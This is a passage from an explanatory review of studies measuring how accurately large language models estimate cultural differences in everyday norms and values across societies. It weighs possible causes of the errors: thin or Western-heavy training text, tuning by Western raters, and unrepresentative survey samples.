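*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 kinds of behavior, such as kissing, talking or reading a newspaper, would be in 10 situations. Language models estimated each society's average rating on the same scale, so their estimates can be compared directly with the survey averages.

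| Model | Spread between societies, as a share of the real spread | Average correlation across societies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

The researchers calculated both figures separately for each of the 150 combinations of behavior and situation, then averaged them. A model therefore gets no credit for correctly estimating that some behaviors are more acceptable than others in every country. The researchers first found the compression in GPT-5, then preregistered the prediction that the other three models would show it, and all three did. Correcting for sampling noise in the survey hardly changed the result.

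The low correlations are arguably worse than the compression. Somebody who knows little about how societies differ should keep their estimates close together, because extreme guesses in the wrong direction produce large errors. In theory, if estimates correlate at 0.27 with the truth, their squared error is smallest when their spread is 27% of the real spread. GPT-5's spread was 49% of the real one. Stretching its estimates to match the real spread would remove the compression but increase their squared error by about half.

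Daryani and colleagues found much less compression. They asked four models (GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8) to estimate what share of people in each of 40 countries would choose each answer to ten World Values Survey questions. They then placed each country on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which has one axis from traditional to secular values and another from survival to self-expression values.

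On average, the models placed countries 0.15 to 0.24 units from their latest survey positions on this map. This is clearly better than putting every country in the center, which would give an average error of 0.40 units. The models' estimates were reliably less spread out than the real positions in only three of eight cases (four models on two axes). The clearest case was Claude on the traditional–secular axis, where its estimates had 65% of the real spread.

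Part of the explanation is probably that each position on the map combines several questions, so errors on single questions can cancel out. The models may also have learned the national results of the World Values Survey, which social scientists have published for decades, whereas the survey of everyday norms took place in 2023 and 2024. If so, good performance on the World Values Survey is weak evidence of how well a model would predict answers to a question that nobody has asked before, which is when an estimate would be most useful.

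The models did worse on change over time. Ten of the 40 countries had moved steadily in one direction since about 2000. When the researchers named the year of each survey, the models reproduced only 45% to 68% of that movement. When they named no year, the models' estimates best matched, on average, a survey taken 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one. Such a lag also complicates comparisons with older data, such as Pew's answers from 2013, because a model that described today's opinions perfectly would get some of those answers wrong. Pew has since surveyed 25 countries about morality (Cooperman 2026, *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*), so researchers could use more recent answers.

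### Thin or one-sided training text

The usual explanation for these errors is that models learn mostly from Western text. On this account, a model that has seen little text about Morocco relies on patterns from countries that its training text covers better. Errors should then be larger for countries that produce less text, as several studies find. Atari told Dolan that the estimates may be more accurate for countries with greater press freedom. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* reports smaller errors in richer countries with more internet access, among the 64 countries it covers.

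Wealth and internet access, however, are correlated with many other things. Eriksson and colleagues also found smaller errors for more developed societies, with correlations of -0.52 to -0.77 between development and error. But developed societies had more typical norms and distinguished more sharply between acceptable and unacceptable behavior. After the researchers adjusted for these two properties, most or all of the relationship disappeared. A model with no particular knowledge of Sweden could predict Swedish norms well if they are close to the average.

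Daryani and colleagues' results don't fit a simple version of the explanation either. The models placed Iran most accurately of the 40 countries, although it has no free press and little English-language text of its own. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, all rich and well connected, were among the five they placed least accurately.

Differences between topics provide better support. In Eriksson and colleagues' data, the models distinguished societies fairly well on kissing and flirting but poorly on talking and reading a newspaper. Across the 15 behaviors, accuracy had a correlation of 0.88 with how often people called the behavior vulgar. The researchers suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in behavior considered vulgar, and rarely about where it is rude to read a newspaper. They call this interpretation provisional because the data cover only 15 behaviors.

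A model may also have information that an English prompt does not bring out. Eriksson and colleagues recovered 22% to 69% of the missing spread, depending on the model, by prompting in local languages for 16 societies. But in a test with four societies, the added differences matched the real ones better in only two of the four models. No model reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) also found that one model's moral judgements varied with the language of the prompt but did not preserve the differences between countries.

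### Tuning by Western raters

Atari also suspects the later stage of training, which uses people's ratings of a chatbot's replies. If most raters are Western, their idea of a polite or proper answer could displace what the model had learned about other places.

The evidence for this is indirect. GPT-2 and OPT had no such training, yet their scores also varied too little between countries in Mohammadi and colleagues' study, so tuning isn't necessary for compression, at least in models that small. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* reports that models from Chinese developers also answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire more like Americans than like Chinese people. These are the models' own answers, not estimates, but they suggest that the developer's nationality isn't decisive. Chinese developers may still train on English text or on replies from American chatbots.

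Training text and tuning would both pull a model's estimates toward Western values, so their effects are hard to tell apart. The most informative test would compare the estimates before and after tuning, as Cheung and colleagues did for omission bias with versions of Llama.

Eriksson and colleagues did find such a pull. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth model the United States was second closest. When the ratings were compared with actual survey answers instead, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies. The models seem to default to their own, somewhat inaccurate, picture of American views.

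### Unrepresentative human samples

Some of the error may come from the human data. Zewail and colleagues collected their main sample online, and Nigerians who fill in online questionnaires are probably more educated and more connected to the rest of the world than other Nigerians. Weighting by age and sex can't correct for this. The bias could make the models look better or worse than they are, depending on how the people missing from the sample would have answered.

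*Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) offers a partial check by comparing national scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with scores built from World Values Survey questions in 15 countries. The two sets of scores rank countries similarly on purity, loyalty and authority, with correlations of at least 0.84. On the other three scales, the correlations are weak or negative. Some of this mismatch may come from using language models to assign the survey questions to scales. Still, the finding that models underestimate purity has better support than the findings about care and equality. Even for purity, similar rankings don't confirm the level of the scores, which a claim of underestimation depends on.

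The survey of everyday norms has a similar weakness, since 70% of participants in the average society were students. Eriksson and colleagues tested whether this mattered by asking GPT-5 about university students. The average correlation with the students' answers was 0.30, compared with 0.28 when the prompt asked about people in general. The society averages also tracked representative surveys reasonably well on three other values, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.85. An unrepresentative sample is therefore unlikely to explain most of the errors in that study, though nobody has checked the 48-country data this way.

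### Whether people would do better

People can also misjudge the moral values of other groups. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, Americans exaggerated the moral differences between liberals and conservatives. The models in Eriksson and colleagues' study understated the differences between societies, so the comparison with human stereotyping is loose. GPT-4o's exaggerated conservative and progressive personas in the crash dilemmas are a closer parallel. A fair human baseline would require people to estimate the values of the same 48 countries. Eriksson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models estimated American norms more accurately than most American participants did, so people might well do worse than the models.

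Including data about a country in the prompt could help more than changing the prompt's language. In *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, which covers 125 countries, the models' accuracy depended almost entirely on a single figure that the researchers supplied for each country. The models' own knowledge of the countries contributed little to this task.
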